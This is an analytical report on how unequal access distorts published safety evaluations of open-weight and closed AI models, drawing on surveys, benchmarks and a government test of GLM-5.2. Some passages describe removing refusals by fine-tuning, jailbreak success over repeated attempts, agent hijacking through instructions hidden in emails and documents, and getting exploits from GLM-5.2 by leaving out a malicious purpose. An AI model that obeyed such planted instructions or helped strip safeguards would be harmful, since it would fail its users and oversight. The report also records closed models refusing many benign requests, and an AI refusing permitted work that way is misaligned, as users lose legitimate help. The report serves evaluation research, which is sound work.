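# Outside evaluation of open-weight models compared with closed frontier models

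## How unequal access could distort the published record

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek, Qwen or Llama. A closed model's parameters stay on servers controlled by the developer or its partners, so outsiders can only send it requests and read the replies. A doctoral student with rented processors can attack an open-weight model for months without asking anyone. To test a closed one, she needs a customer account, must accept the terms of use, and can reach the model only through filters she cannot inspect.

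Unequal access plausibly distorts the hazard record, meaning the published findings about what harm models could do or have done, in both directions. Four mechanisms tend to make closed models look safer by comparison. Open-weight models attract more testers, testers often compare the weights alone with a closed product and all its safeguards, refusals cut capability tests of closed models short, and closed developers influence what others publish. Usage logs have the opposite effect, because an operator can see misuse of a hosted service, while often nobody can see misuse of downloaded weights.

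### More testers find more flaws

Researchers have ordinary reasons to prefer open-weight models, most of them unrelated to hazard. *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* (2026), a benchmark of professional planning knowledge, deliberately covered 22 open-weight models and 3 closed ones, because closed models can change without notice, open weights permit inspection, and planning offices with sensitive data are more likely to run open-weight models. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) also warn that a provider can alter or withdraw the system behind a fixed product name, after which nobody can repeat the experiment. They cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Scientists who act on this concern will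 test open-weight models, so the flaws they find will be in those models.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that an open-weight model and a closed model have 20 flaws each, and that every team testing a model has a 5% chance of finding any given flaw, independently of the other teams. The probability that *n* teams all miss a given flaw is 0.95ⁿ, so the expected number of flaws found is 20 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ). If forty teams test the open-weight model and five test the closed one, they find about 17.4 and 4.5 flaws respectively. The published list for the open-weight model would be almost four times as long, even though both models have the same number of flaws.

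The result depends on the assumptions, and they are easy to vary:

| Assumption changed | Flaws found by 40 teams in the open-weight model | Flaws found by 5 teams in the closed model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4 | 4.5 |
| The open-weight model has only 10 flaws | 8.7 | 4.5 |
| The 40 teams share so many methods that they amount to 8 independent teams | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| Each team testing the closed model has a 34% chance of finding a flaw | 17.4 | 17.5 |

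The case with only 10 flaws is the troubling one because the better model ends up with the longer list. With these numbers, the open-weight list would have to be nearly four times as long as the closed model's to be evidence of more flaws. The gap shrinks considerably if teams share methods, which seems realistic because academic teams reuse one another's public attack tools. A handful of developer-supported evaluators could make up for their small number, but the 34% figure implies that each would need to be about seven times as effective as an ordinary team.

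Access to weights may also raise the 5% itself. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies of model evaluation and safety in *EvalSafetyGap*. They point out that outsiders can attack open weights directly and study the model's internal activity, which nobody can do through a closed model's interface. They conclude that a model can have more known failures because it is easier to test.

The distortion described so far applies to counts. If each team instead measures the share of harmful requests that a model answers, forty teams should get the same average as five, with a smaller margin of error, though the highest published figure will tend to rise with the number of teams. Not every open-weight model attracts forty teams, since testers concentrate on a few well-known ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper et al., 2026) describes thousands of models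 on sharing sites such as Hugging Face, with no infrastructure for evaluating them at that scale and high computing costs for any test that involves retraining.

### Bare weights and guarded products

A model's trained habit of refusing harmful requests is stored in its weights, so anyone who downloads the weights gets it too. The operator of a closed service adds further protection around the model, such as filters, monitoring and account bans. A team that compares downloaded weights running on its own machine with a closed service is therefore comparing a component with a finished system. Michaelov and colleagues call the resulting difficulty the credit assignment problem. An outsider cannot attribute a closed product's behaviour to the language model inside it, because hidden instructions, filters, web search and other parts all shape the reply.

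In another invented case, two models have had identical safety training, and each complies with 30 of 100 harmful requests when tested without a filter. The closed model is served behind a filter that stops 90% of those answers, so 3 get through. A results table would show 30% for the open model and 3% for the closed one, and a reader might well conclude that the closed model's developer is ten times better at safety training.

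The calculation assumes that the filter catches every harmful answer with the same probability, which is probably false. The requests that get past a model's own training are often disguised, and a good disguise may get past the filter too. If the filter stops only 60% of those answers, the product's rate is 12%. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. Somebody who makes 20 independent attempts against a 3% rate succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. In Ulurmak and Kurban's collection of public results, for example, the robustness of Claude Opus 4.5 falls from 0.95 for a single attempt to 0.37 for a hundred, on a scale where 1 is best. However, a company that hosts the open weights behind an equally good filter brings its own product's rate down to 3%, and the difference disappears.

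The 30% against 3% figures are plainly wrong as a comparison of safety training, but fair as a comparison of what a malicious user can get. They may even understate what that user can get from the open-weight model, since the user can also retrain it until it stops refusing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published in November, warns that ordinary tests of inputs and outputs give only a lower bound on a model's worst-case behaviour. An evaluator who wants the upper end has to tamper with the weights.

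### Refusals in tests of capability

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when it attempts a task. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task, but the evaluator still has to decide how to count it in the score.

A closed model might be able to solve 80% of a set of 100 hacking tasks but refuse 60 of them at random, attempt the other 40 and solve 32. If refusals count as failures, it would score 32%, while an open-weight model that can solve only half the tasks but never refuses would score 50%. Dropping the refused tasks gives the closed model 32 out of 40, which is the correct 80%.

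That repair works only because the refusals were random. Suppose the model can solve 80 of 100 tasks but refuses 60 of those 80. It then solves 20 of the remaining 40, scoring 20% if refusals count as failures and 50% if they are excluded. If it instead refuses the 20 tasks it can't solve and 40 that it can, the two scores are 40% and 100%. An evaluator who sees 32 solutions and 60 refusals, and doesn't know why the model refused, can conclude only that it is able to solve between 32% and 92% of the tasks.

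Saban, Bannur and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *GlobeBench*, a benchmark unrelated to hazards, in which models had to predict how a software environment, a game or a database would respond to an action. Four Claude models refused a total of 3,696 items, nearly always because of Anthropic's safeguards against cyber misuse, while six open-weight models gave usable answers to all but one of 9,792. Saban and colleagues scored refusals as failures. Claude Opus 5, which refused 1,044 of the 1,632 items, therefore scored 15.93%, below the older Claude Opus 4.8 at 20.04%, although it was right on about 44% of the items it answered. The twelve closed models together led the open-weight ones by 8 percentage points. Leaving out the unanswered items would widen the lead to about 14 points, but that figure is also distorted, because the safeguards reacted to particular kinds of content.

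Evaluators differ in how they handle refusals. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, counts refused attempts as failures in its raw score on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, excludes them from the pass rate and reports model refusals separately from provider blocks. *PentestEval* (2025), which tests models on the stages of a break-in, repeats refused runs. That was reasonable when only 6 of 648 exploit-writing runs ended in a refusal, but it will not help much against a filter that blocks the request every time.

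Refusals have since become a much bigger obstacle, at least in cybersecurity. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) built 430 tasks from known software vulnerabilities and divided the requests into safe ones, such as explaining a flaw, and risky ones, such as writing a working exploit. Five of seven closed models refused every risky request and between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. Three open-weight models rarely refused and succeeded at 59% to 64% of the risky tasks whose results the authors could check. Because the five closed models would not write exploits for a customer, the benchmark doesn't measure how well they can write them. Its scores would still put the open-weight models first if read as a ranking of offensive ability. Refusals can also halt an evaluation, as when the nonprofit SaferAI left its test of Claude Opus 4.7 unfinished.

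### Developers' influence and missing logs

The developer of a closed model decides which outsiders get early or deeper access, and on what terms. Those terms may include publication review, which lets the developer read the evaluator's report before it is published and sometimes ask for changes. Even if the developer suppresses nothing, an evaluator who hopes to test the next model has some reason to soften criticism of the current one. The developer of an open-weight model has the same leverage before release but loses nearly all of it once the weights are released.

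Ulurmak and Kurban describe opposing selection pressures. Academics tend to publish new, successful attacks and leave failed attacks and negative replications unpublished. Developers' reports may emphasise the defences they evaluated and omit attacks they never ran. If academic attack papers lean towards open-weight models and polished safety reports come mostly from closed developers, both tendencies make open-weight models look less secure relative to closed ones. How strong each tendency is remains an empirical question.

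Developers can also make their own closed models look worse in the published record. Saebo and colleagues recount Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access, could exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and that engineers with no security background had obtained working exploits overnight. Ordinary outside testers could not have produced that finding, and it entered the record because Anthropic chose to publish it.

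Misuse reports have a different bias, toward closed services, because their operators can watch for patterns of abuse, ban accounts and write up the cases. Tse and colleagues list the loss of this visibility among the risks of open release, because once the weights are out, the developer cannot monitor deployments or trace a particular misuse to its source. As one remedy, they suggest studying abuse on comparable closed services to infer what people are doing with downloaded models. A lack of reported misuse of an open-weight model is therefore weak evidence that nobody is misusing it, since misuse could go unobserved.

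Use of open-weight models can sometimes be logged too, because many people run them through hosting companies, which can keep logs if they choose. A closed developer that sees misuse decides whether to publish it, so a long list of incidents may reflect the company's candor as much as the model's danger.

### Openness, country and developer

If open-weight models still did worse without any of these biases, openness would not necessarily be the reason, because the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the leading closed ones are mostly American.

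Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence found that 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories outranked the best American open model on a leaderboard of user votes, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. The pattern has lasted. Eight of the ten most heavily used models on the routing service OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese, according to a count by Mozilla, an advocate of open models, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US offerings* (2026). By contrast, the top ten models in the general Arena ranking for 16–22 November 2026, reproduced in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), all came from Google, Anthropic and Meta, and the best-placed Chinese model was 22nd. Arena measures users' preferences rather than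 capability. On the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of benchmarks, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, as the software developer Simon Willison noted when Kimi's weights were about to become public.

A comparison labelled "open against closed" usually also compares Chinese companies with American ones, and particular firms that each have their own budget for safety training. In the planning benchmark, 17 of the 22 open-weight models were of Chinese origin, and all 3 closed models were American. The choice of which models to test can cause the same confusion, since a laboratory that examines DeepSeek because it is Chinese still adds to the record on open-weight models.

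Ulurmak and Kurban acknowledge that in their ten-model panel, access goes together with developer identity and documentation practice. All four closed models are American. Of the six open-weight models, three are Chinese, two are American and one is French. In robustness over a hundred attempts, Llama 4 (0.52) and the French Mistral Large 3 (0.48) score higher than all four closed models, while the three Chinese models and Microsoft's Phi-4 score between 0.15 and 0.22. Most of these scores are estimates from different kinds of tests, so the ranking is weak evidence. Still, the wide spread among the open-weight models is a good reason to distrust any single average for them.

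Evaluators can make better comparisons by holding some factors fixed. They can include an American open-weight model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, compare one company's open and closed models, or run the same weights with and without a filter. None of these comparisons fully isolates the effect of openness, because companies choose which models' weights to release and may hold back the ones that worry them.

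### When a worse record is accurate

There is a serious case that open-weight models deserve a worse record than closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of scientists, finds that their safeguards are easier to remove and that nobody can reverse a release. Tse and colleagues, one of whose two organisations releases open-weight models, accept both points and conclude that a level of capability that is tolerable behind a controlled service can be too dangerous to publish as weights. Attackers can undo safety training with a small number of harmful examples, and one skilled group can do this and pass the altered model to everyone else. On this view, a flaw found in the same way in both kinds of model is more serious in the open-weight one.

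Some evidence of a real difference also comes from tests where the number of testers doesn't matter. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) ran 72 models through one benchmark and found a median violation rate of 23.7% for the 26 closed models and 72.8% for the 46 open-weight ones. Because a single team measured these rates, extra testers cannot explain the gap, but model size and release date might. The study examined both as influences on safety, and the one closed model that did conspicuously badly, with a violation rate of 93.3%, was an old version of GPT-3.5. Using the same benchmark also does not remove the difference between testing bare weights and testing products with added safeguards. The result makes it unlikely that extra testing of open-weight models explains the whole gap in the published record, but it does not show how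 much of the gap comes from openness.

Advocates of open release answer that scrutiny itself contributes to safety. Tse and colleagues make this argument in terms of accountability. Researchers outside the company can check a developer's claims against what the model actually does, and regulators, civil society and businesses that build on the model can evaluate it too. Red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, can use the same public tools as a real attacker. A long list of known flaws is therefore partly a sign that oversight is working, while a closed model may have a short list only because few people could examine it.

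The argument is right about information but seems weaker about fixing flaws. When somebody finds a flaw in a closed product, the operator can fix it for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but the old copies remain and users don't have to switch. Tse and colleagues concede this, and add that the benefits of outside scrutiny depend on people having the skills and coordination to act on what they find. They also favour staged release, in which vetted outsiders test a model before the weights become public. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026, so some of the scrutiny took place while the release decision could still change.

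Many policy discussions concern marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as the extent to which an open-weight release raises or lowers a risk relative to existing alternatives such as closed models. Estimating it requires measuring those alternatives accurately, which is where unequal access does the most damage. If an evaluator takes a closed model's refusals as proof of inability, the baseline is too low and the open-weight release looks more dangerous than it is. If the evaluator removes every safeguard and measures raw capability, the baseline is too high, because few real attackers could get that much out of the closed product. The baseline should be what a determined customer could extract despite the safeguards. Measuring that takes long, persistent attacks on closed services, which are the tests outsiders find hardest to run.

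## Surveys of research papers and developers' safety documents

Measuring how unevenly outsiders cover open-weight and closed models would require a representative sample of safety papers and a record of which models each one tested, and with what access. The closest surveys differ slightly from this, counting either what researchers in general do with the models or what developers publish about safety. They show fairly clearly which tests outsiders can't run on closed models, but much less clearly where researchers spend their effort.

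### Research that needs the weights

Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, studied what scientists can do with downloadable weights that they cannot do through a developer's service. For *The Use of Open Models in Research*, they chose eight families of open-weight models, from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to Meta's Llama 3 (2024), and searched for papers that named a family in the title or abstract. They reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers for each family, 557 in all, and kept the 258 that used a model in a way that required its weights. Some papers were counted under more than one family, so the numbers of separate papers are 516 and 242.

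For comparison, they reviewed about 200 papers on closed models. They found 129 that used GPT-4 or Claude 3, and a separate search turned up 8 more whose authors had fine-tuned an older OpenAI model, meaning that they had trained it further on their own examples. From the two samples they derived eight kinds of use:

| Kind of use | What researchers do | Needs the weights? | Share of the 258 papers |
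|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further for a particular task or subject | Mostly | 67% |
| Examination | Study its parameters and internal activity | Mostly | 27% |
| Compression | Shrink it to run on less hardware | Always | 27% |
| Modification | Change it in other ways, for example by editing single layers | Always | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | Train it further on large amounts of general text | Always | 8% |
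| Combination | Merge models, or join a language model to an image model | Always | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Run it on different chips and devices | Always | 1% |
| Prompting | Send inputs and read the outputs | No | Not counted |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several of these things.

All 129 papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3 used prompting, and none fine-tuned either model. The 8 fine-tuning papers all used OpenAI's fine-tuning service. By June 2025, that service accepted up to 512 megabytes of training data unless the customer asked for more, offered three training methods, and returned only a few summary statistics about the training. OpenAI had halved the data limit while Miller and colleagues were working on the study.

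Several uses that require a model's weights are also standard methods of safety testing. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, and an attacker who can examine its internal activity can calculate which inputs are most likely to get past them. Miller and colleagues describe one experiment in which researchers used a model's internals to design images that controlled its output more than 80% of the time. In another, a group in Singapore located the layers that matter most for safety and edited them to resist attacks. Outsiders cannot do either to a closed model unless its developer arranges it, so there are almost no public results from this kind of test on closed models.

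However, a closed model's limited fine-tuning service is sometimes enough for this research. In one of the 8 fine-tuning papers, researchers trained both GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open-weight Llama 2 on a few harmful examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo then refused fewer harmful requests. Fine-tuning it on more than 50,000 harmless examples also weakened its safety training.

Researchers need only prompts to test whether a model can be made to drop its refusals, shows bias, makes false statements, or obeys malicious instructions hidden in a document. The CSET study can't show which kind of model gets more of this testing, because its authors discarded papers that merely prompted an open-weight model. Its totals of 258 for open-weight models and 137 for closed ones also don't show that scientists do twice as much research on open-weight models. The authors picked eight open-weight families and mainly two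 closed ones, took at most 100 papers for each, and stopped looking at closed models when further papers revealed no new uses.

The sample also consists of older papers, dated 2019 to 2024, and was not limited to safety research. The papers could come from any field, though most are in computer science. GPT-2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 account for 157 of the 258, and Alibaba's Qwen models, the only Chinese ones in the sample, account for 17. Most of the models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, small enough to run on one graphics processor or a small cluster. University researchers, who work with what they can afford to run, contributed to 87% of the papers. Flaws found in this literature are therefore mostly in small, ageing models and may not carry over to the largest open-weight models of 2026.

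### Results that other researchers can repeat

Michaelov and colleagues go further than CSET and argue that closed models are generally unsuitable for reliable scientific inference, partly because versions change or disappear and hidden components may shape the output. For example, both versions of GPT-3.5 in the prime-number comparison are now unavailable, so nobody can rerun it.

Their third reason is that closed services withhold information that many tests require. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, but a closed service usually returns only the chosen words or, at most, the probabilities of a few leading candidates. To test whether a model has some grasp of the physical world, for example, a researcher might give it a sentence about a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead, then compare the probabilities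 of "leaves" and "water". Neither word is likely to be the model's first choice, so the researcher can't make the comparison from the generated text alone. She could ask the model which word makes more sense, but that partly tests its ability to answer questions, and earlier work suggests that this method favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models. Many of those are closed, so the substitute test may overrate closed models.

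The same limit affects research on rare harmful behaviour. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a particular dangerous answer, someone with the weights can calculate that probability directly. A customer would need 10,000 attempts on average to see the answer once, and the operator might close the account first.

Michaelov and colleagues accept the use of closed models to show that a system can do something at least once, and to produce answers that people can check, such as mathematical proofs. They consider measuring how a closed model behaves, or comparing it with another model, acceptable "only in principle". Providers would have to let researchers choose an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period and give credible assurances about both. Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that did all this. A fair comparison of the underlying models would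 also require providers to offer them without the surrounding filters and hidden instructions.

One objection is that the most capable models are closed, so researchers who avoid them will study weaker ones. The authors reply that closed access makes performance comparisons unreliable, so claims of superior performance are a poor reason to choose a closed model. This seems right for many questions about how language models work, but less convincing for research on hazards. If a closed model is the best at writing exploits, testing a weaker open-weight model doesn't measure the danger from the closed one, even if the test is perfectly repeatable.

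They also consider the cost and expertise needed to run open-weight models. They argue that cheap results are of little use if nobody can rely on them, and that open-weight models are becoming cheaper and easier to run. Hosting companies now run many of them at low prices, and research infrastructure in the United States and Europe gives scientists free access to the internal states of widely used ones. They concede that open weights do not guarantee sound results either. If a test's questions were in the training data, the score may be too high, and outsiders can rarely check whether they were. None of the eight model families in the CSET study came with its pretraining data.

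The authors also make an exception for research on the harms of products people use, because a single example of harmful behaviour can matter. This exception covers much of the hazard record. A jailbreak, an input that gets round a model's refusals, proves that a failure was possible, even if the company fixes it a week later. But a measured refusal rate, or a failure to find any jailbreak, applies only to a version that other researchers may never be able to test. If journals followed the authors' advice and rejected papers that ignore these problems, published outside research on closed models would probably contain fewer rates and comparisons and a higher proportion of demonstrated failures.

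Michaelov and colleagues cite surveys which found that the use of closed models in research is common and in many cases growing. This makes it doubtful that open-weight models attract far more testers of every kind. Nearly all testers who need the weights use open-weight models, but among those who need only prompting, the difference could be small, or closed models could even attract more testers.

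### Safety results in developers' documents

Developers' own publications are the other large source of safety findings. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, looked for safety results on 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found results for 31 (3.6%), The Indian Express reported in October. Nine of the 31 had results available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models, and the other 13 presumably came with statements too general to count as results.

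According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), a news report in Arabic, the researchers went through model cards, release notes and technical reports. They counted only numbers or substantive conclusions about harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities in a particular model, and did not accept a company's general claim to have trained or evaluated its models for safety. DeepSeek, for instance, has a public document describing its safety evaluations and attack tests, but the document describes policy and does not give results for a named release.

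SemiAnalysis also did not apply a main model's results to its other sizes and versions, which has a large effect on the disclosure rate. A company that releases a model in ten sizes and publishes results only for the largest has a rate of 10%, while a competitor that releases only the largest size and publishes the same results has a rate of 100%. SemiAnalysis warned against using the rates to rank companies. The total includes 116 research models and 741 intended for products, and an obscure release counts as much as one with millions of users.

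The 3.6% figure covers open-weight and closed releases together. SemiAnalysis recorded whether each model's weights were available, so it could compare the two groups, but it published only combined totals. It also gave no comparable figures for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety documents for some of their major launches, but a fair comparison would also have to count all their minor releases, which would probably lower their rates considerably.

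The firm also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities in all three areas of cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. This finding depends much less than the previous one on how one counts releases, though a developer that had published tests in only two of the areas would not qualify.

Companies may test models without publishing the results, so a low disclosure rate does not prove that they rarely test. If companies tested 90% of their releases and published results for 4% of those, the disclosure rate would be 3.6%. It would also be 3.6% if they tested only 4% and published results for 90% of those. The public would see results for the same small share of releases either way, and could not tell from the rate alone whether companies were withholding results or failing to test.

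Some tests cannot be usefully counted in such surveys. In July 2025 CAICT, a research institute under the Chinese government, released safety evaluations of 15 models from three companies. Most of the results are anonymous, according to the newsletter ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so readers cannot match them to models. A survey of developers' documents would also miss the 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that the Beijing group Fangcun AI ran in October 2026, although those results name the model. Fangcun used the company's public interface, without DeepSeek's funding or any special access, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*.

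The research organisation RAND reviewed only open-weight models in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). The researchers argue that developers mostly use evaluation practices designed for closed deployment, which don't account for the distinct risks of releasing weights. They propose "proportional evaluation" and checked 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026 against four criteria (PE1 to PE4). One family met all four, and most met none.

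The finding that most of the 37 families met none of the four criteria is more informative than the finding that only one met them all. A demanding set of criteria might produce a single perfect score even if every other family met three of the four. But if most met none, that is at least 19 families, and no more than 18 can have met any one criterion. The weakness is therefore widespread, and fewer than half of the families can have narrowly missed a perfect score.

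Stephen Casper co-wrote both the RAND paper and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. He and his co-authors on the second paper knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing the effects of harmful retraining before release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also calls such testing uncommon. Because it cites both Paskov and Casper, it shows that other experts accept their assessment but does not add an independent count.

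RAND's result shows that most open-weight releases lack the evaluations these authors consider necessary, although, as with the Chinese releases, a reviewer can only give credit for disclosed tests. The result cannot show that open-weight developers are less careful than closed ones, because there is no matching score for closed models, and criteria designed for the risks of releasing weights don't apply in the same way to a company that keeps its weights private.

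### Scores that mix documents with behaviour

Missing documents become a more serious problem when somebody turns them into a safety score. Ulurmak and Kurban tried to combine the two kinds of evidence in their ten-model audit. They gave each model a score between 0 and 1 for capability and for six aspects of safety, drawing on developers' reports and independent tests. They describe the exercise as exploratory. The averages for the safety scores are:

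| Aspect | Four closed models | Six open-weight models | Models with a directly reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to a single attack | 0.91 | 0.79 | 7 of 10 |
| Resistance to 100 attempts | 0.34 | 0.29 | 2 of 10 |
| Resistance to flattering or agreeing with the user | 0.82 | 0.72 | 9 of 10 |
| Privacy | 0.65 | 0.45 | 6 of 10 |
| Transparency | 0.59 | 0.39 | 6 of 10 |
| Ease of outside audit | 0.67 | 0.33 | 3 of 10 |

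The closed models average 0.66 across all six rows, and the open-weight models average 0.50. More than half of that gap comes from the last two rows, which concern documentation and governance, so much of the difference reflects what developers publish rather than how their models behave. The two groups are nearly level on resistance to 100 attempts, arguably the most relevant measure for a determined attacker.

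The separate rows are also unreliable, because many of their scores are estimates. The paper marks 13 of the 70 scores as estimates, but its separate table of sources classifies 27 that way. On the second count, 19 of the 36 safety scores for open-weight models are estimates, compared with 8 of 24 for closed models, and 6 of those 8 belong to xAI's Grok 4. The widest gap in the table is in ease of audit, where all six open-weight scores are estimates of 0.33. The paper also excluded models with too little public information, so the panel leaves out the worst-documented developers.

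Open-weight models score lower on ease of audit, even though anyone can download and examine them. The score measures the evidence available for governance and auditing rather than technical access. A company can release a model's weights with almost no record of how it tested the model, while another keeps its weights private but publishes long reports and gives selected evaluators access.

Ulurmak and Kurban recommend keeping three records for each model. The first would cover the model's behaviour, including the attacks used and the number of attempts. The second would identify the exact version and the origin of every figure, including estimates. The third would cover assurance, meaning who ran the evaluation, what access they had, how they handled conflicts of interest and what others can inspect. Ulurmak and Kurban do not treat open-weight or closed models as inherently safer, and they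 want access reported separately from behaviour so that difficulty in auditing a model is not counted as a dangerous answer.

Keeping these records apart would also make it easier to count how many papers tested each kind of model. The authors noted which models each surveyed paper studied, where applicable, but they organise their findings by subject and do not report this count. It would need to separate prompting from tests that require weights, since their coverage differs so much, and to include both outside tests and developers' reports. If a developer publishes nothing, any capable laboratory can run the missing tests on an open-weight model after release, but on a closed model outsiders can run only the tests that a customer account allows.

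## Government tests of open-weight and closed models

If the developer cooperates, two government institutes can sometimes test a closed model with its filters switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. They are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). This access corrects most of the error that refusals cause in capability tests, but it helps less with comparisons of safeguards, and governments still decide which results the public sees.

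### Filters off for capability, on for safeguards

The Chinese developer Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares it with closed American models and with other Chinese open-weight ones. The testers downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own cloud servers, while they called OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services. For each kind of test they used a different arrangement of trained refusals and system-level safeguards, meaning the filters and other protections that an operator runs around a model:

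| Kind of test | Closed models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | System-level safeguards off, trained refusals active | Weights alone, trained refusals active |
| Safeguards and security | System-level safeguards on, as for the public | Weights alone, as somebody would self-host them |

The capability comparison is close to like for like because CAISI tested the closed models with their filters off, though a model trained to decline some tasks could still score below its actual ability. Filters make a large difference to the results. In CyberDualEval, refusals put most of the closed models behind the open-weight ones on the risky tasks. CAISI, testing without filters, found the strongest closed models well ahead.

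Self-hosting creates a different risk of error, because a badly configured copy can perform worse than the original. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2, with 8 bits per parameter instead of 16, since Z.ai seemed to serve that version to users. It checked its set-up by reproducing Z.ai's published scores on two science and mathematics benchmarks. An evaluator could also have underrated GLM-5.2 by leaving out a prompt supplied by Z.ai, without which the model scored 5 to 10% lower on the mathematics benchmarks.

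In the safeguard tests, the closed models had a layer of protection that GLM-5.2 lacked. Testing GLM-5.2 without one is reasonable for judging what someone can do with downloaded weights. But CAISI did not test Z.ai's own service or any other company's hosted version, and it warned that such tests could give different results, especially on security and safeguards. It also did not test copies of the model that had been modified to remove refusals, so it describes the safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

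In principle, CAISI could have separated the effects of safety training from those of filtering. For the capability tests, it had versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without system-level safeguards. If it had put the same harmful requests to those versions, readers could have compared the companies' safety training directly.

### Writing exploits for Chrome

The most informative test of hazardous capabilities is ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. Sixteen markers record its progress, from reproducing a crash to running any code the attacker wants, and the score is the percentage of available markers it reaches. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4, Opus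 4.8 38.1, GPT-5.5 40.7 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.2.

The gap is smaller on other tasks. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%, compared with 48.4% for Opus 4.8, 65.6% for Mythos Preview and 70.5% for GPT-5.5. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9, a difference well within the margin of error. Averaging scores across many subjects would therefore make GLM-5.2 look closer to the leading closed models than it is at writing exploits.

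However, few attackers could get that much out of the closed models, because the public versions have their safeguards switched on. A typical attacker might get more help from the model that scored 21.4 than from one that scored 38.1, though CAISI's capability scores can't show whether this is so. The scores are more useful for estimating how much help anyone might get from a future open-weight model once it catches up.

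### GLM-5.2's mixed safeguard results

GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests for help with hacking. It still refused most of them when CAISI tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks and kept whichever worked best, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which call for working exploits without stating a malicious purpose, it refused none of them. The model seems to refuse based on stated intentions more than on the work requested, so an attacker may only need to leave the malicious purpose out of the request.

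Ten tasks is a small sample. A model that randomly refused a quarter of such requests would still have about a 6% chance of refusing none of the ten, so the result makes frequent refusals unlikely but does not rule out occasional ones.

GLM-5.2 gave full answers to sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American models, and its answers were more detailed than the American models' answers. The graders checked whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but not whether the answers were correct. A high score is therefore evidence that a model's refusals are weak, but not that its answers would help someone make a biological weapon.

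GLM-5.2 did better in tests of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that the model reads while working for a user. CAISI chose the most promising of 31 public attacks for each situation, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2. It then used an automated system to find attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. This ranking is tentative because the tailored search covered only one malicious task and one route of attack. The choice of attacks still affected the result, since GLM-5.2 would have had a perfect score if CAISI had used only the public ones.

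### Measuring the gap in months

Both institutes also express the difference between models as a delay. CAISI uses a method from the statistics of school examinations. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI fits these numbers to the results of many models on many benchmarks, and can then identify which older American model had about the same ability as a new Chinese one.

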